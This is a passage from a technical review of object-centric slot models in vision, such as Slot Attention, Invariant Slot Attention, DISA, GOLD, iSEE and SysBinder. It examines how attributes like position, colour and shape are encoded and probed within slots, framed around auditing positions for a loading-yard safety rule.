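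Good masks were a poor guide to what the slots contain. On Multi-dSprites, removing the penalty from GENESIS raised its adjusted Rand index from 85% to 96%, while its disentanglement of objects fell from 90% to 64%. Slot Attention's 98.8% on CLEVR is also an adjusted Rand index, so it may be weaker evidence than it seems, even for the separation of objects inside the slots.

Informativeness differs widely between attributes, which the averages don't show. Dang-Nhu reports it as an error, so lower is better, whereas other work usually reports accuracy. On Multi-dSprites, the probes for MONet with attention masks had errors of 4 to 6% on the three colour channels and about 75% on horizontal and vertical position. This version takes its masks from the attention network when it draws the image, so the slot doesn't have to record the object's position accurately. The errors for GENESIS were about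 10% for colour and 35% for position. This pattern is a problem for the loading yard, where the rule depends on position and not on colour.

GENESIS has an advantage because its slots already have two parts, one for the mask and one for the object's appearance. On Multi-dSprites, all the importance for position and orientation was in the mask part. For shape, size and colour taken together, 60% was in the appearance part and 40% in the mask part. Dang-Nhu attributes this split to shape, which affects both an object's outline and its appearance.

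### Slot Attention on simple shapes

Spies, Russo and Shanahan (2022) measured how mixed the code is in the slots of Slot Attention itself, in *Sparse Relational Reasoning with Object-Centric Representations*. They used two sets of simple flat images: Sort-of-CLEVR, which has coloured circles and squares, and the Relations Game, which has small block figures. They trained a large model that kept the full image resolution and a small one that worked on a coarser grid.

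They used the attention masks to match slots to objects. They kept a slot only if its mask had exactly one outline and covered a small enough part of the image, and used the centre of the outline to identify the object. They then trained tree-based probes on the 20,000 slots they had collected.

Disentanglement ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 and completeness from 0.33 to 0.49, and the large model scored higher on both datasets. On Sort-of-CLEVR, the probes were 92 to 95% accurate for position, 90% and 96% for shape, and about 92% for colour. On the Relations Game, they were 75 to 86% accurate for position but only 51% and 69% for size, where guessing would give 33%.

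The appendix swaps the definitions of disentanglement and completeness, defining "completeness" as a coordinate encoding only one attribute. The caption of the results table refers to Eastwood and Williams's definitions, so the numbers are probably under the right headings. If they aren't, disentanglement is 0.33 to 0.49 and the coordinates are more mixed than they appear.

If the headings are right, the coordinates are fairly specialised, but each attribute is spread over several of them. The small model's slots have 32 coordinates. Its completeness on Sort-of-CLEVR is 0.40, the score an attribute would get if it were spread evenly over eight coordinates.

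Spies and colleagues suspect that matching errors explain most of the difference in disentanglement between the two models. When the matching procedure confuses two nearby objects, the probes learn from wrong labels, which tends to lower the scores. Selecting slots probably raises the scores, though, because it discards many slots that failed to capture a single object.

They also plotted the slot coordinates that mattered most for position against the true positions and found a roughly linear relation, up to a rotation. The slot held something like a map of the image with its axes turned. Such a rotation counts as mixing under DCI, since each coordinate then carries some horizontal and some vertical position. It would not harm the yard rule, because rotating the axes doesn't change the distance between a person and a vehicle, provided that every slot uses the same map and someone has worked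 out its scale.

### Testing for directions instead of coordinates

Gandhi and colleagues tested for linear structure more directly, using images in sets of four. The first two images are identical except that one object changes in one attribute, for example from red to blue. The other two show the same change in an object that differs from the first in at least one other attribute, such as shape. Subtracting the slots within each pair gives two estimates of the red-to-blue direction. If a slot is a sum of one contribution per attribute, the two estimates should agree.

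The researchers measured agreement between two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For comparison, they computed the cosine between delta directions for different attributes.

| Images | Model | Same change | Different attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Easy | Slot Attention | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| CLEVR-Easy | SLATE+ | 0.75 | 0.16 |
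| CLEVR-Hard | Slot Attention | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| CLEVR-Hard | SLATE+ | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| CLEVR-Tex | SLATE+ | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| CLEVR-Tex | Slot Diffusion | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| MOVi-C | CODA | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The objects in CLEVR-Easy differ only in colour, shape and position. CLEVR-Hard adds size and material, CLEVR-Tex has realistic textures, and MOVi-C has rendered objects against natural backgrounds. SLATE+ decodes its slots with a transformer, while Slot Diffusion and CODA use diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step.

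In every row, directions are more similar for the same change than for different changes, so slots have some additive structure. But a cosine of 0.66 is an angle of 49 degrees, which is far from parallel, and a cosine of 0.22 is an angle of 77 degrees.

Suppose each estimate is the sum of a direction common to all objects and a remainder specific to the case, and that the remainders of different cases are unrelated. If the estimates have equal length, the cosine between two of them is the common direction's share of the squared length. On CLEVR-Easy, about two thirds of the change in a Slot Attention slot would then be common to all objects, and the rest would depend on the object or be noise. On MOVi-C, the common share would be 22%.

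Part of the remainder may be harmless. Slot Attention starts from random slots, so two runs on the same image can give slightly different results. Slots can also contain information about other objects that the decoder ignores, as Brady and colleagues noticed in their experiments. Repeating the test on the same pair with new random starts would show how much of the 49 degrees comes from this noise.

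Gandhi and colleagues attribute the low value on MOVi-C to slots that split or merge objects, but a less additive code for realistic objects would also produce it. The paper gives no measure of spread for the averages and doesn't state whether negative cosines keep their sign. The sign affects how to read the comparison column, because two random directions in a slot of 64 coordinates have an average cosine of zero with signs and about 0.10 without them.

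Both pairs in a set go from the same old value to the same new value, so their agreement shows that the contributions of colour and shape add together. The test also leaves open whether changes in a single attribute are consistent, for example whether moving an object by one metre adds the same vector wherever the object starts.

Another measurement by Gandhi and colleagues suggests that the code is not quite linear. They collected the delta directions of each attribute and computed the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent directions over which they spread. For position it was 5.6 in Slot Attention on CLEVR-Easy and 8.1 in SLATE+ on CLEVR-Hard. Objects standing on a flat floor have only two position coordinates, so a fully linear code would give at most 2. Some of the excess must come from the object-specific remainder, because the ratio for material on CLEVR-Hard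 was 3.2, although material has only two values and switching between them needs just one direction. The rest may mean that the slots hold position on a curved surface. All these ratios are small compared with the 64 or 192 coordinates of a slot, and Gandhi and colleagues take them as support for an approximately linear code.

They also edited images by taking a delta direction from one pair of images, adding it to the slot of an object in a third image and decoding the result together with the unchanged slots. In their example pictures, the object changes in the intended attribute with both simple and diffusion decoders. Moving a slot along the main axes of an attribute's delta directions gives smooth changes. On CLEVR-Hard, the first axis for colour mostly makes the object lighter or darker, and on CLEVR-Tex two axes for position correspond roughly to horizontal and vertical movement.

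The pictures are persuasive illustrations, but they come without a success rate. A clean edit also requires less accuracy in the slot than a correct probe reading does. A strong decoder has learned to produce plausible objects, so it may turn a slightly wrong slot into a good blue cube, whereas a probe applied to the same slot would reproduce the error.

### What is known about photographs

These tests use artificial scenes because they need images in which every attribute of every object is known. The evidence for photographs is much coarser. In *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) connected slot models to a language model and had it answer questions about pictures. The language model received only seven slots from each picture, which a small network translated into its input format. Both the small network and the language model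 were trained on general question-and-answer data, so the "probe" had roughly three or seven billion parameters.

GQA, one of the question sets used, has four types of question. Across six slot models, accuracy was 57 to 59% on attributes, 40 to 47% on object category, 74 to 80% on whether an object is present, and 41 to 47% on relations between objects. Some of the attribute questions are about position, so the attribute figure doesn't measure either colour or location alone.

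It is also hard to tell how much of the 57 to 59% comes from the slots, because many questions have few plausible answers. A version with the smaller language model that received random noise instead of the image still answered 38% of all GQA questions correctly. Slot models reached 50 to 54%, and DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder that supplies 196 vectors per picture, reached 58%. There is no noise baseline for the attribute questions alone.

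SugarCrepe, another set, comes closer to testing whether attributes stay with the right object. The model has to choose between a true caption and an altered one, for instance with two attributes swapped. With the smaller language model, slot models chose correctly in 68 to 77% of cases, DINOv2 in 82%, and the version with random noise in 49%. So slots preserve a good deal of this information. They did worse than DINOv2, which isn't designed to separate objects, but DINOv2 had 28 times as many vectors.

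Singh and colleagues also checked whether correct answers came from the right slots. They used gradients to estimate how strongly a small change in each slot would affect the answer. They then measured how well the masks of the most influential slots overlapped with the region that the question was about, and counted wrong answers as zero. The best slot model answered 68% of the questions in this test correctly. Its average overlap score was 39% when based on its predicted masks as a whole and 14% when only the most influential slots counted. Gradients are a rough guide to influence, and a second method of estimating it gave an even lower score of 9%. Still, the gap suggests that many correct answers depended heavily on slots other than the one covering the object.

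These results don't show where in a slot an attribute is encoded. A language model of this size could learn to read attributes that occupy separate dimensions, are mixed linearly or are mixed nonlinearly, so we can't infer which kind of code the slots use from its accuracy.

### Mixed coordinates, partly ordered directions

DCI scores well below 1 can occur alongside cosines well above 0 if slots hold attributes along directions that are slanted relative to the coordinates. In an extreme case, a slot has 32 coordinates and holds four attributes along random, mutually orthogonal directions. The cosine for the same change is then exactly 1, and a linear probe recovers every attribute perfectly. But the expected disentanglement is only about 0.15 and the expected completeness about 0.08, or 0.36 and 0.20 if squared weights are used to measure importance.

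On Sort-of-CLEVR, where Spies and colleagues measured four attributes, their small model scored 0.62 and 0.40. The comparison is rough because tree-based probes tend to concentrate their importance on fewer coordinates, but it suggests that the coordinates in a trained slot are better sorted than chance would predict. One might expect this if parts of the architecture treat the coordinate axes differently from other directions. However, the cosines of 0.56 to 0.75 on the CLEVR datasets are clearly below 1, so real slots are less orderly by direction than this extreme case.

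The directions of different attributes may also overlap, so a reading of one attribute can shift when another changes. Suppose a vehicle's position is measured by projecting its slot onto the delta direction for a one-metre step. If the red-to-blue delta has the same length as the one-metre delta and a cosine of 0.22 with it, repainting the vehicle would appear to move it by 22 cm. A fitted linear probe can avoid this if its weights are at right angles to the colour direction, just as the weights $(1, -1)$ removed velocity from the position reading in the first section's example. The reading will still be off by an amount that varies between vehicles if the position code is curved or the object-specific remainder falls along the probe's weights.

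## Reserving parts of the slot for position, size and shape

An engineer can reserve certain numbers in the slot for position before training and build the network so that position ends up in them. This is an attempt to keep colour from disturbing the position reading. An auditor then doesn't need a probe to find those numbers, but still has to check that they encode position. It also matters whether the rest of the slot contains a second copy of the position, because the part of a world model that predicts the future could rely on that copy while the safety checker reads the reserved numbers.

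### Separate variables for where and what

The idea is older than Slot Attention. Attend, Infer, Repeat, or AIR (Eslami, Heess and colleagues, 2016), goes through an image one object at a time. It gives each object one variable for whether it is present, one for where it is and one for what it looks like. The decoder draws the object in a standard frame. A spatial transformer then moves and resizes the drawing according to the "where" variable. The network that draws the object gets no information about where the drawing will go, so the "where" variable has to supply the position and scale.

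SQAIR extended this design to video. SPACE and related models predict positions relative to the cells of a grid, so they can process many objects in parallel. However, *Invariant Slot Attention* (Biza, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) points out that the encoder in AIR still works in the coordinates of the whole image. The encoder therefore has to learn to treat an object the same way wherever it is, which the decoder does automatically.

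### How Invariant Slot Attention uses an object's own frame

Biza and colleagues move the whole computation into a coordinate frame attached to the object. Besides its vector, each slot $k$ has a position $S_p^k$ and a scale $S_s^k$, both with a horizontal and a vertical component. These start at random or learned values, and each round of attention refines them.

Let $u_n$ be the coordinates of patch $n$, which run from −1 to 1 across the image. The method first expresses them relative to the slot's current frame:

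$$r_n^k = \frac{u_n - S_p^k}{S_s^k}.$$

It then computes keys and values from the patch's features $x_n$ and these relative coordinates:

$$\text{key}_n^k = f\big(K x_n + g(r_n^k)\big), \qquad \text{value}_n^k = f\big(V x_n + g(r_n^k)\big).$$

Here $K$, $V$ and $g$ are learned linear maps and $f$ is a small network. In ordinary Slot Attention all slots share one set of keys and values, whereas here each slot has its own. Biza and colleagues found the extra cost negligible for about ten objects. The slots compete for patches as before, which gives each slot a share $a_n^k$ of each patch. The shares determine the new frame:

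$$S_p^k = \frac{\sum_n a_n^k u_n}{\sum_n a_n^k}, \qquad S_s^k = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_n (a_n^k+\epsilon)\,(u_n - S_p^k)^2}{\sum_n (a_n^k+\epsilon)}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. So the position is the centre of mass of the slot's attention map, and the scale is its standard deviation along each axis. The weighted average of the values updates the slot vector, and the next round begins with the new frame. After the last round, one extra pass computes the final frame without changing the vector.

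Suppose a slot attends to three patches at horizontal coordinates 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with shares of 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Its position is 0.3 and its scale is 0.071, so the patches have relative coordinates −1.41, 0 and 1.41. If the object moves left by 0.5, the position becomes −0.2 but the relative coordinates stay the same. They also stay the same if the object doubles in width, because the scale doubles too. The slot vector therefore receives the same input in all three cases, provided the patch features haven't changed.

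The decoder copies the slot vector across a grid, as in ordinary Slot Attention, but adds an embedding of the relative coordinates instead of the absolute ones. The learned network therefore draws the object in the object's own coordinate frame, and the four numbers determine its position and size in the image.

Most of the tests used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the masks matched the true objects. On CLEVRTex, which has textured objects and backgrounds, Slot Attention with a small image encoder scored 54.5%. A frame with position alone raised this to 66.8%, and a frame with position and scale raised it to 78.8%. With a stronger encoder, ResNet-34, Slot Attention reached 91.3%, and the full frame added only 1.6 points. Both methods scored about 99% on CLEVR. On single images from cars in the Waymo Open dataset, the frame improved the score from 27.6% to 39.8%, though many masks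 were still wrong.

The position frame also helped the model generalise to positions it had not seen, when Biza and colleagues trained it on simple block shapes in the left half of the image and tested it on shapes anywhere. In a separate test, the version with the frame needed only a quarter to a half as many training images to reach the same score.

They also tried adding orientation, which they estimated from the longest axis of the attention map and limited to 45 degrees. This raised the mask score from 92.9% to 93.3% on CLEVRTex but lowered it from 39.8% to 31.2% on Waymo. They suspect the estimate is unreliable for symmetrical objects, since a ball or a square box has no longest axis.

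### What the four numbers mean

The mask scores don't show whether the position numbers are accurate. An auditor can at least see from their formula that they give the centre of a patch of attention in image coordinates, which can differ from the centre of the object. If a container hides the front half of a six-metre van seen from the side, the centre of the visible half is 1.5 m from the centre of the van, and the horizontal scale halves. This is a large error in the loading yard, where the rule sets a limit of 2 m.

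Attention to the background also shifts the result. Suppose an object centred at a horizontal position of 0.8 covers 20 of an image's 256 patches. If its slot gets all of those patches and 2% of every other patch, the formula returns 0.63. This shift towards the middle of the image is larger for small objects, so it doesn't cancel when a checker subtracts a person's position from a vehicle's.

Training also has some influence on the frame, because errors in the reconstructed image pass back through the formulas for position and scale and adjust the attention map. When Biza and colleagues blocked this path in the version with rotation, the CLEVRTex score fell from 93.3% to 73.4%. They take this to mean that the path produces more useful frames. But a frame that is useful for reconstruction may not have its origin at the object's true centre, so an auditor would still have to compare the slot's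 position values with measured positions.

Scale is also ambiguous because it depends on both the object's size and its distance from the camera. A small van nearby can have the same scale as a large van further away.

The advantage over an ordinary slot is that known geometry can replace part of a probe. With a fixed camera above flat ground, a standard formula converts the image point where a vehicle touches the ground into a position in metres. If the attention map fills an upright rectangle evenly, the rectangle's lower edge is $\sqrt3$ times the vertical scale below its centre. A checker could therefore estimate the contact point from position and scale and apply the camera formula without training a network for this step. The method fails if something hides the vehicle's wheels.

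### Position that gets around the frame

The relative coordinates keep position out of the slot vector only if the patch features don't already contain it, and Biza and colleagues found that these features can. An image encoder usually pads the image with zeros, which affects the features of patches near the edge. In the small encoder, this effect stays close to the edge. ResNet-34 has many more layers, so each patch feature depends on a larger area of the image, and Biza and colleagues report a pronounced leak of position into the features.

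They also gave the model free access to the pose by appending position, scale and rotation to the slot vector before each update. With the small encoder, this raised the CLEVRTex score from 79.6% to 85.4%. With ResNet-34 it made almost no difference, and they suggest that this encoder was already passing on the absolute position. So a model can find objects better when the separation is weaker, and someone who chooses a model by its mask score may choose one that mixes pose information into the rest of the slot.

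Some training tasks require the vector to include position. If the model predicts depth instead of colour, moving a car further away changes the values it must output, so the car's appearance in its own frame is no longer constant. On Waymo, the position frame gave no improvement with depth targets until the researchers added absolute coordinates back. The score was then 45.2%, but it varied by about 12 points between runs.

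### Separating shape from texture

Invariant Slot Attention leaves everything except position, scale and orientation in one vector. Shape is harder to remove from that vector because it affects both an object's outline and its surface appearance. Dang-Nhu gives the same reason for the mixed contents of the mask part in GENESIS. A part that controls the mask tends to encode whatever the outline depends on, not only the object's position.

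*Explicitly Disentangled Representations in Object-Centric Learning* (Majellaro, Collu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DISA, an extension of Invariant Slot Attention designed to separate shape from other attributes. Each slot has 32 numbers for texture (which includes colour and material), 32 for shape, two for position and two for scale.

The design uses two encoders and two decoders. The shape encoder receives only a filtered image that emphasises edges. Invariant Slot Attention runs on its output and produces the shape vector, the position and the scale. The texture encoder receives the original image, and the model averages its features using the final attention map to produce the texture vector. One decoder produces the mask from the shape vector, and the other renders the surface from both the texture and shape vectors. Both decoders work in the object's own coordinate frame.

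The mask decoder has no access to texture, so the shape vector has to describe the outline. The texture decoder also receives the shape vector, so the texture vector doesn't have to repeat the outline. The shape vector could still encode everything and leave the texture vector empty, but the filter makes this difficult by removing much of the colour.

The filter, a Sobel filter, computes the horizontal and vertical changes $G_x$ and $G_y$ at each pixel and keeps $\sqrt{G_x^2 + G_y^2}$. DISA applies it to the red, green and blue channels separately and averages the results, which hides some colour differences better than others. On a black background, pure red and pure green blocks have equally strong edges, since each differs from black in one channel. A yellow block differs in two, so its edges are twice as strong. The filter also preserves the edges within strongly patterned materials.

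A penalty on the variance of each texture and shape coordinate across slots is meant to remove the remaining entanglement. It should pull together the texture codes of, say, a red cube and a red ball, while the reconstruction loss keeps the codes for red and blue apart. Majellaro and colleagues think the architecture contributes more than this penalty.

They tested the separation by training small networks to predict each attribute from the right part of the slot and from the wrong one. On Tetrominoes (coloured blocks on black) and Multi-dSprites, predictions from the wrong part were about as good as guessing. The networks couldn't predict colour from the shape vector even on Tetrominoes, where edge strength might have carried some information about it. On CLEVR6, colour stayed in the texture vector, but shape leaked into it and material leaked into the shape vector. On CLEVRTex, both kinds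 of information leaked, and even predictions from the right parts weren't especially good.

The separation didn't usually make the model worse at finding objects. DISA's mask score was higher than Invariant Slot Attention's on CLEVR6 (97.0% against 93.9%) and CLEVRTex (79.2% against 71.3%), but lower on Tetrominoes (94.4% against 99.3%).

The probes covered colour, material and shape but not position, the attribute the yard rule depends on most. The only evidence for position and scale is example pictures, in which changing the reserved numbers moves or resizes an object without changing its shape or texture. On CLEVR6, texture swaps also looked cleaner in pictures than Majellaro and colleagues had expected from the probes. A convincing edit is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the slot contains no information about the edited attribute.

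When trained on Tetrominoes and CLEVR, whose backgrounds never change, DISA tended to learn loose masks that included some of the area around each object. These masks don't capture the object's outline, so the texture vector would have to encode its shape. Adding slight random changes to the colour of the input image solved this. Majellaro and colleagues don't know whether more detailed fixed backgrounds cause the same problem, which matters for scenes filmed by a fixed camera, such as a loading yard.

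### Separating what an object is from how it appears in a scene

Another possible boundary is between attributes that an object keeps and attributes that depend on the scene. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Global Object-Centric Representations via Disentangled Slot Attention*, assign appearance and complete shape to the first group and position, size and orientation to the second. Their model, GOLD, learns a catalogue of $C$ vectors $e_1, \dots, e_C$, one for each type of object in the dataset. For slot $k$, it selects from the catalogue with weights $y_{k,c}$, which a method called Gumbel-Softmax pushes towards a single choice:

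$$s_k^{\text{int}} = \sum_{c=1}^{C} y_{k,c}\, e_c.$$

A separate vector describes how this object appears in the current scene. The attention step uses both vectors, and each has its own recurrent update. The decoder then joins them to reconstruct patch features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. The background has its own encoder and decoder.

The catalogue limits what the lasting part can store. Choosing exactly one of ten types carries at most 3.3 bits, while recording one coordinate to one part in a hundred takes 6.6 bits. The choice therefore can't also contain an accurate position, unless the model encodes more by mixing types. The scene-dependent vector has no such strict limit. A KL penalty discourages storing details of appearance there but doesn't prevent it.

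Chen and colleagues measured how often the model recognised an object's type across scenes. Accuracy was 77% on a version of CLEVR with ten object types, 80% on SHOP (rendered household objects) and 85% on GSO (scanned everyday objects). Clustering the slots of three models that have no catalogue gave at most 71% on any of these datasets. When they replaced GOLD's special attention step with the ordinary one, accuracy fell to 37–40%. For photographs of tabletops with 11 types of object, they reported mask quality but not recognition accuracy.

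The evidence for the separation itself is visual. Exchanging the scene-dependent vectors of two objects made the objects swap places and change size and orientation while remaining recognisable. No probe was used to test whether either part contained information that belonged in the other.

This design would help with the yard rule differently from a position frame. If every catalogue entry represents one type of vehicle or a person, someone can label the entries once and then read each object's class from the entry chosen for it. But Chen and colleagues set the size of the catalogue to the true number of types, which is rarely known outside a constructed dataset. People also change shape as they walk or carry things. Position, size and orientation share a vector without named coordinates, so the checker would need a probe to extract position.

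### Reserved positions in video

Several video models from 2026 also divide the slot. STAITUS, from *Rethinking Object-Centric Representations for Video Dynamics Modeling* (Wei, Nejjar and Fink, 2026), has separate parts for appearance, position and scale. It uses the reference frames of Invariant Slot Attention on top of DINO features and reconstructs the colour image by placing each slot according to its pose. *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) also aims to find objects regardless of their position. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) instead separates an object's lasting identity from its appearance in the current frame.

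The most detailed measurements come from Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026), in *iSEE*. They divide a slot of 64 numbers into 60 for appearance, $a^k$, and four for position, $p^k$. The appearance part receives image features $h_n$. The position part receives only a fixed code $c_n$ for each patch, made of the sines and cosines of its two coordinates. The score that determines how much of patch $n$ goes to slot $k$ adds two terms:

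$$M_n^k = q_a(a^k)\cdot k_a(h_n) + q_p(p^k)\cdot k_p(c_n).$$

A slot attracts patches that match both its appearance and its position. The two matches produce a single attention map, and each part of the slot has its own recurrent update. Only the four position numbers determine where the decoder places the object and how large it is. Invariant Slot Attention recomputes the position from the attention map in every round, whereas iSEE carries it forward as part of the slot.

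The split is useful when one object hides another. If a slot's attention near the object's last location falls below half of its earlier maximum, iSEE freezes the appearance part. A separate small network keeps updating the position part, and normal updates resume when the object comes back into view. LA-CATER consists of rendered videos in which cones cover a target and sometimes carry it away. When the camera was still, the target returned to its original slot after 86% of occlusions with iSEE, compared with 32% with SlotContrast, the slot model that iSEE builds on. On real driving videos, the rates were 48% for iSEE and 29% for SlotContrast.

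### Position in pretrained features

Paudel and colleagues object that the appearance part in STAITUS still contains position, because DINO features already do. A vision transformer such as DINO normally adds a position code to each input patch, and the code can remain in the output. Paudel and colleagues cite *What DINO Saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) for this, and also take an alternative from it. Pawlowsky and colleagues removed the learned position code from DINOv2 and then fine-tuned the network to reproduce the original features.

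To measure the leak, Paudel and colleagues trained a small nonlinear probe to predict an object's centre. They first subtracted each object's average position, so the probe couldn't score well by recognising an object and recalling where it usually is. These are the results on MOVi-C, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than the average:

| Input to the probe | Numbers | $R^2$ for position |
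|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 features | 384 | 0.833 |
| DINOv2 features without the position code | 384 | 0.552 |
| Whole SlotContrast slot | 64 | 0.597 |
| iSEE, appearance part | 60 | 0.525 |
| iSEE, position part | 4 | 0.727 |

The reserved part describes position best among the slot codes, but the appearance part still contains considerable information about it. The appearance part's score of 0.525 is close to that of an entire ordinary slot. Paudel and colleagues attribute this to position that remains in the features even without the code. They don't say how it gets there, but the fine-tuning may be partly responsible because its target features contained position. An object's surroundings and apparent size can also indicate where it is.

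The objection to STAITUS is plausible, although it is based on the input features and not on a test of STAITUS itself. A weaker form of it applies to iSEE. The objection also applies to GOLD's scene-dependent vector, which is supposed to hold position, but less to GOLD's catalogue, because a choice among ten types can hold very little information. Limiting how much information a part of the slot can hold may protect that part better than filtering its input.

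Because of the leak, splitting the slot while still using ordinary DINOv2 features lowered the rate of correct returns from 78% to 71% in SlotContrast with the freezing step added. Switching to the features without the position code raised it to 82%. A second score measures how often a box at the predicted position overlaps the target's true box, averaged over several overlap thresholds. Over all frames, this score fell from 23% to 20% with the split, then rose to 69% with the new features.

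The training loss also affects the position part. iSEE includes a term that makes each slot resemble itself in the previous frame more than it resembles any other slot. When the term covered all 64 numbers in the slot, the $R^2$ of the position part on LA-CATER was 0.69. Restricting the term to the appearance part raised this to 0.94. Two objects in different videos can be in the same place, so a loss that requires every object to have a distinct code makes it harder to learn a consistent code for position.

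An $R^2$ of 0.94 leaves a typical error of about a quarter of the standard deviation of the object's position, and the 0.727 on MOVi-C leaves about half. For a vehicle whose position has a standard deviation of 4 m, the errors would be roughly 1 m and 2 m. A better probe might reduce these errors, but naming the four numbers in advance doesn't make them accurate enough for a rule with a 2 m limit.

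### Attributes without a geometric handle

Reserving part of the slot works best for attributes that can be tied to the geometry of the image. Position and apparent size have simple formulas, and orientation has a rough one. Shape is tied to the geometry more weakly, through the mask. An object's distance and physical size can't be determined from one image without more information, such as the camera's height or the object's type. Biza and colleagues also note that their reference frames are two-dimensional, so they don't capture an object turning away from the camera or bending.

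A model could also reserve part of the slot for colour by averaging the red, green and blue values under each attention map, just as it averages coordinates, though the result would change with the lighting. None of these models does this. DISA puts colour and material into the same 32 numbers, and Majellaro and colleagues leave the arrangement inside each group to future work.

Velocity can be defined naturally as a change in position, but class has no such formula. A person and a vehicle differ in outline, surface and size, and no single measurement of the image separates them in every pose. In DISA or iSEE, testing for class would require training a probe on the remaining numbers in the slot. If position has leaked into those numbers, the probe may still predict class from position.

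## Letting the model learn one block per attribute

One approach divides every slot into blocks. The designer chooses only the number of blocks, and training determines what each one holds, so the approach also covers attributes without a geometric formula, such as class and material. *Neural Systematic Binder* (Singh, Kim and Ahn, 2022) introduced this arrangement as the "block-slot representation", along with SysBinder, a model that learns it from unlabelled images. (This is Gautam Singh, not the Singh who tested slot models on photographs with Schaub-Meyer and Roth.) Ideally, each block holds at most one attribute and each attribute sits in a single block. Disentanglement measures the first goal and completeness the second, when both are computed over blocks instead of coordinates.

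### How SysBinder fills its blocks

A slot with $M$ blocks of $d$ numbers has $Md$ numbers in total. SysBinder used eight blocks of 256 on CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Tex, and 16 blocks of 128 on CLEVR-Hard. Either way, a slot has 2,048 numbers, while the models that Singh and colleagues compared SysBinder with have 64 per slot.

Each round begins as in Slot Attention, with whole slots competing for patches. The weighted average that a slot takes of its patches, called the readout, also has $Md$ numbers. SysBinder cuts the readout of slot $n$ into $M$ equal segments and passes segment $u_{n,m}$ only to block $m$:

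$$s_{n,m} \leftarrow \text{GRU}_m(s_{n,m},\, u_{n,m}), \qquad s_{n,m} \leftarrow s_{n,m} + \text{MLP}_m(\text{LN}(s_{n,m})).$$

GRU is the gated recurrent unit from Slot Attention, MLP is a small network, and LN rescales the block's numbers. In Slot Attention, one recurrent unit updates the whole slot, so information can move between any two coordinates. SysBinder updates each block separately, so the update of block 3 doesn't use block 5. The blocks still affect each other indirectly, because the query that determines which patches the slot attends to is computed from all of them. A learned linear map produces the readout, so training can send any information to any segment.

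The round ends with a bottleneck. Every block number $m$ has its own memory $C_m$ of $K = 64$ learned vectors called prototypes, which all slots share. The model compares the block with each prototype and replaces it with a weighted mix of them:

$$s_{n,m} \leftarrow \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{s_{n,m} C_m^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right) C_m.$$

Suppose there are three prototypes, with scaled scores of 3, 1 and 0. The new block consists of 84% of the first prototype, 11% of the second and 4% of the third. Two blocks with the same scores become identical, even if they differed before.

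After three rounds, a one-layer transformer called the block coupler lets the blocks of each slot exchange information. It also adds a code for the block's number, so the decoder can distinguish a colour block from a shape block. The decoder, another transformer, receives all the blocks and predicts the image as a sequence of 1,024 discrete codes, each standing for 4 by 4 pixels. The training loss measures only how well the decoder predicts these codes and does not reward keeping attributes apart.

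### Why prototypes favour one attribute per block

In a related model, each block must equal exactly one prototype. *Neural Language of Thought Models* (Wu, Lee and Ahn, 2024) explains the model's design with a counting argument. Suppose objects come in five colours and five shapes. A single code for the whole object needs 25 prototypes, one for each combination, while separate blocks for colour and shape need five each, or ten in all.

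This explains why a block shouldn't hold several attributes at once, but it doesn't rule out every mixed code. If an object's colour and shape are represented by numbers $c$ and $s$, each from 0 to 4, one block could store the remainder of $c + s$ after division by 5, and another the remainder of $c + 2s$. An object with colour 3 and shape 4 would get the codes 2 and 1. Ten prototypes are again enough, and the two codes together determine both attributes, but each block depends on colour as much as on shape.

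The argument fits SysBinder less well, because its blocks can mix prototypes. Singh and colleagues examined the weights and found that a block usually draws on several, so it can hold many more values than its 64 prototypes. A single block could not otherwise represent the 137 colours of CLEVR-Hard. On CLEVR-Easy, the eight colours and three shapes form only 24 combinations, which would fit into one block's prototypes, yet SysBinder still develops separate blocks for colour and shape.

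The model may learn one block per attribute because that code is easier to learn. One in eight objects is red, but only one in 24 is a red cube, so a prototype for "red" gets three times as many examples as one for "red cube". The code based on remainders would also be hard to learn, because the decoder would have to combine both blocks to work out either attribute. These are reasons to expect one block per attribute, but they don't prove that training will produce that code.

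When Singh and colleagues removed the prototype bottleneck in experiments on CLEVR-Easy, disentanglement and completeness fell significantly, while informativeness and mask quality stayed the same. The prototypes therefore seem to affect how the slot arranges its information more than how much it holds.

A stricter bottleneck can do harm. *Neural Concept Binder* (Stammer, Wüst and colleagues, 2024) adds a way of inspecting and naming what SysBinder's blocks contain. Stammer, Wüst and colleagues compared several ways of making each block choose a single prototype. They trained decision trees on 2,000 examples to predict shape and colour on CLEVR-Easy, and shape, colour, size and material on CLEVR. The table gives the mean accuracy (%) and standard deviation over three training runs.

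| How blocks use prototypes | CLEVR-Easy | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mix (original SysBinder) | 99.8 ± 0.2 | 98.9 ± 1.2 |
| Mix in training, single prototype afterwards | 92.5 ± 5.5 | 86.2 ± 10.4 |
| Gradual move to a single prototype in training | 95.8 ± 4.9 | 88.9 ± 14.8 |
| Single prototype throughout (model of Wu and colleagues) | 84.4 ± 8.5 | 54.1 ± 18.8 |
| SysBinder with nearly a single prototype from the start | 22.9 ± 0.0 | 36.5 ± 0.0 |

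The figures in the last row exactly match random guessing, so that model learned nothing useful. The large standard deviations in the middle rows show that success with single prototypes depends heavily on the random start.

### SysBinder's tests

Singh and colleagues compared SysBinder with IODINE, Slot Attention and SLATE, a slot model with a transformer decoder. They matched slots to objects by their masks and used tree-based probes to compute the DCI scores. For SysBinder, they summed the importance of the coordinates in each block. On CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard, SysBinder's disentanglement and completeness scores were nearly twice those of the other models. Only SLATE and SysBinder could handle the textures in CLEVR-Tex. SysBinder also found objects more accurately, and its slots were more informative.

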